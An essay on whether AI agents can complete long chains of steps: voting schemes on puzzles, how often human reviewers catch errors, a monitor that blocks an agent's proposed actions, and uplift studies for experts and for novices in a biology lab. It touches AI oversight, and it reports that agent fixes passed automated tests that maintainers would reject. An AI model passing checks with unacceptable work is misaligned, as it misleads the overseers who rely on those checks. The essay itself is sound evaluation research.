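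Before the full run, the researchers had also tested the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it got no move wrong both times. With an error rate near one in 1,000, each test would contain only about ten errors, so this result rules out heavy overlap between the two sets of errors but not a few troublesome moves among a million. The full run did contain some, including one that took 18 rounds of voting before the right answer won.

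An evaluator who tested GPT-4.1-mini alone on the 20-disk puzzle would have recorded complete failure. That score would have been accurate, but it would have poorly predicted what someone could do with the same model and a voting program.

### Why a known plan makes this easier

The experiment tested only execution. Every call received a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the model never had to work out what the next step should be. An agent fixing a software bug has no such strategy to follow, and voting on each step can't correct a bad plan.

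The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide into separate steps. A short line of text describes the whole position, so a new model call needs no memory of what came before. In a large software project, the information needed for the next step may be scattered across many files and earlier decisions.

Counting votes is simple too, because each position has one right move under the strategy. But two programmers can write equally good functions that have almost no lines in common, and a program that looked for exact matches would count them as different answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model would also make mistakes.

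The vote also takes place before any action has an effect. An agent can ask for ten versions of an email before sending one, but it can't learn how the recipient would have replied to each. When a step's result is visible only after the step is taken, checking that result comes too late to prevent harm.

The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle, but say they wanted to test how reliably models carry out long chains of steps. In a preliminary extension to multiplying large numbers, some agents proposed ways to split up the problem, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces. The researchers call the results promising, but leave open whether there are important problems that can't be divided into steps this small.

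### When one step is too hard

Voting helps only when the right answer is the most likely one. If a model gets a certain move right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, requiring a three-vote lead lowers its success rate on that move to 23%, and requiring a ten-vote lead lowers it to 2%.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports moves like this in a much shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Two blocks of n coloured pieces must swap places on a single row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the Hanoi experiment, the models received the strategy and made one move per call.

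On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces a side it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 pieces a side.

The success rates also show that some moves were much harder than others, which limited how much voting helped. With 11 pieces a side, o4-mini completed all 143 moves in 14% of runs without voting and 76% with a required lead of three votes. If every move had been equally hard, 14% success would mean 98.6% accuracy per move, and voting would have raised success to more than 99.9% instead of 76%.

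Pushkin and Abbé call this a "no-recovery bottleneck". After a wrong move, the next call receives the wrong position without any history and treats it as a normal starting point. Separating the calls keeps confusion in one call from affecting the next, but it also removes the history that might reveal an earlier mistake.

Their method, LEAD, keeps the single-move calls and adds a longer look ahead when those calls disagree. It works as follows:

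1. The software asks for the next move several times, each in a separate call. If all the answers agree, it accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves from the current position, and also from the position one move earlier.
3. The software discards any sequence that contradicts the moves it has already accepted.
4. Each remaining sequence casts a vote for the current move, and voting continues until one move leads by three.

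Writing out eight moves can expose an error, because a wrong move may lead to a dead end a few moves later, which the model can then fix within the same answer. Starting one move earlier also helps, because a move that the model gets wrong at the start of an answer may be easier after a correct one. This effect was strong in GPT-5.2, which stayed accurate for the rest of a sequence if its first move was right.

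With LEAD, o4-mini solved the puzzle in all 50 runs with 11 pieces a side. With 12, its success rate was 56%, compared with 16% for voting on single moves. With 13, where single-move calls failed, LEAD succeeded in 76% of runs. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in every run with 13 to 16 pieces a side and in 80% of runs with 17, which requires 323 moves.

The score was higher with 13 pieces than with 12. This may be partly chance, but it would also make sense if success depends more on which hard positions occur than on the number of moves. Looking ahead also slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the easy moves, which is a reason to look ahead only where the single-move calls disagree.

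LEAD prevents errors better than it undoes them. If the single-move calls all return the same wrong move, the software accepts it without looking ahead and then discards any sequence that contradicts it. To go back, an agent would need a way to reject a move it had already accepted.

Different models also tended to fail on different moves. Pushkin and Abbé therefore suggest that checking with a second model might catch errors that more votes from the same model would miss, but they didn't test this.

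### What human reviewers catch

Researchers need to know which steps are wrong to measure how many errors a person catches. Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study recorded five misses in 40 trials, which suggests a detection rate of about 88%. But the study was small and used everyday tasks, so it is a weak guide to how well people check months of engineering work.

The evidence from coding is less direct. In a March 2026 research update in its *Notes*, METR looked at fixes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Software project maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's automated tests.

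This measures how much the tests miss by the maintainers' standards. If half of the passing changes are acceptable and each change is an independent step, only about 3% of five-step projects would have only acceptable changes. The maintainers evidently catch many problems that the tests miss, but we can't calculate what share they catch without knowing which problems they overlooked. They may also have rejected some working code because it was hard to maintain.

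The agents didn't get to respond to the maintainers' objections. METR warns against reading benchmark scores as a measure of usefulness "without more elicitation or human feedback". If reviewers explained what was wrong and sent the code back, the agents might turn many of the rejected fixes into acceptable ones.

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long estimated how often people miss errors when checking work. In the best-known handbook of human reliability analysis, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann assume that someone checking another person's routine work misses about one error in ten with written instructions and two in ten without them. These are planning figures for plant operations, not measurements of people supervising AI agents.

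The handbook also estimates how much a second checker helps when both people tend to miss the same errors. Under what it calls high dependence, the second person's chance of missing an error that the first missed is (1 + N)/2, where N is the second person's ordinary miss rate. If each person ordinarily misses 10% of errors, the second misses 55% of those the first missed. Both therefore miss 5.5% of all errors, compared with 1% if they were independent.

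In the earlier 50-step example, the chance of success is 56% with one checker, about 71% with two highly dependent checkers, and 94% with two independent ones. A second checker still helps when the two are highly dependent, but some of the benefit depends on choosing one that would look for different problems.

### Trust and attention

A checker can also catch a smaller share of errors as the agent improves. In 1993, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who monitored an automated system alongside other work missed more of its failures when the system had been consistently reliable. Similarly, a reviewer who has approved a hundred of an agent's steps, all correct, has less reason to read the next one closely.

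Suppose that an agent improves from 90% to 99% success per step, but its reviewer comes to trust it too much and catches only half of its errors instead of nine in ten. Success over 50 steps is then 77%, compared with 95% if the reviewer had stayed alert. The weaker agent with the alert reviewer achieved 56%, so in this example over-trust wastes much of the improvement but doesn't reverse it.

Human review also gets harder as the volume of work grows. According to METR, Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Unless people there spend far more time on review, each line gets less human attention than it used to. AI reviewers can do some of the reading, but Iyengar's study of language-model judges showed that they often accept the same wrong answers as each other.

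Software can instead screen actions before they happen. In September 2026, METR researchers described a monitor that examines each action an agent proposes during an evaluation and can block it. They set out the claims that must hold for the monitor to be effective, the evidence for each, and the remaining gaps. Unlike a review of the record afterwards, such a monitor could protect against irreversible actions.

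### Experts working with models

An expert can catch errors that a novice can't, but the agent may save the expert less time because the expert already works quickly. Let c be the time needed to instruct the agent and check one attempt, as a fraction of the time the expert would need to do the step alone. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expert spots every error, and the agent retries until it succeeds, a step takes c/p of the original time on average, so the agent saves time only if c is less than p.

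For example, if checking takes 60% as long as doing the work and half of the attempts are wrong, the expert needs 20% more time with the agent than without it. If 90% of the attempts are right, the expert needs a third less time than without the agent.

This may help explain why experienced developers in a 2025 study took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they had expected to be faster. The 16 developers worked on 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use the tools on each task. The study measured time rather than missed errors, but it shows that even experts can misjudge how much a model helps them.

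The figure is a poor guide to current tools. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second round of this research and warned that the study was probably missing data on the most active adopters of AI. METR attributed the missing data mainly to developers' higher expectations of the tools, and partly to a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thought developers were probably gaining more from AI by then than in early 2025.

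Indirect evidence also suggests large gains among AI researchers. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher there can do. His conclusion depends on standard economic assumptions about how people divide their time, and code merged per day isn't the same as research completed.

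METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a more controlled design. Every participant had the same task of making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active human time.

People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people working with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The task was fixed, which avoids one weakness of the developer studies, where people may choose different work when they have AI.

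Both groups had an AI model, so the pilot measured the gain from a newer model, not from having AI at all. It also didn't separate the effect of human checking from the effect of Fable 5 making fewer mistakes or producing better ideas. Comparing the results with those of the two models working alone would help separate these effects.

The task was unusually easy to check. Participants could run the script and time it, so they could tell quickly whether a change had helped and undo it if it hadn't. Designing an experiment or interpreting an ambiguous result requires much more expert judgment. The 1.8 figure comes from a pilot on a single task, and is therefore best read as an estimate for experts who get fast, objective feedback.

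### Novices in a laboratory

Someone without experience may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps such people with practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either with AI models (77 people) or without AI (76 people). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

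The five tasks used harmless materials but together modelled a workflow that someone could misuse. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from assessed the results. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had their safety filters switched off.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks:

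| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Core task: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core task: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core task: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core workflow. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the other group succeeded at this task.

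The AI group also made more progress within tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and tracked how many people completed each one. For 21 of the 22 steps, all but the final step in assembling DNA, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. These results suggest a modest benefit that the completion rates for whole workflows did not show.

A benefit at every stage should compound into a larger benefit overall, just as small failure rates do. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If AI gave that advantage independently at each of three stages, completing all three would be almost three times as likely. The observed completion rate was slightly lower with AI, but nine successes are too few to show whether the advantage compounds. If AI had doubled the odds of completing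 the workflow, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

Multiplying success rates underpredicted the number of completions in both groups. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, so the virus success rate already reflects both tasks. Multiplying it by the success rate for assembling DNA predicts about two completions in each group, when there were four and five. The numbers are small, but they are what we would expect if the same capable people succeeded at several tasks, just as agents' successes cluster on easier tasks.

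### Why the novices gained so little

A model can be less useful to people who can't check its answers, as a DNA assembly task showed. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and the models often suggested the wrong materials or generated incorrect sequences. Participants with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the others, but they were no better at recognising mistakes and didn't get the request right any sooner.

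Participants could send their assembled DNA for testing and get the results within a day. The results showed whether the product was right, but not necessarily which earlier step had gone wrong. An expert might have rejected the wrong materials before starting, or used the test result to find the error. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise incorrect answers or ask useful follow-up questions.

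Another obstacle, besides checking, was that people in the laboratory had to do everything by hand. In the earlier calculations, an agent did the steps and a person checked them. A model can explain how to handle cells without giving someone the skill to do it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows the movements. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped the model spot a problem. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, weren't clearly more successful at growing cells.

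These results are evidence against assuming that a model that answers single questions well will enable a novice to complete a long physical task. Many tests of biological knowledge would miss this difficulty, because a wrong answer to one question doesn't affect the next, while a contaminated sample can ruin days of lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, tests novices on eight computer-based benchmarks, six of which use multiple-choice questions or short written answers.

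The trial doesn't show that low completion rates make a model safe. It used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models may make fewer errors in choosing materials, and future users may be better at getting help from them. The participants also worked without human guidance. A novice with occasional help from an expert could have caught a much larger share of the models' errors.
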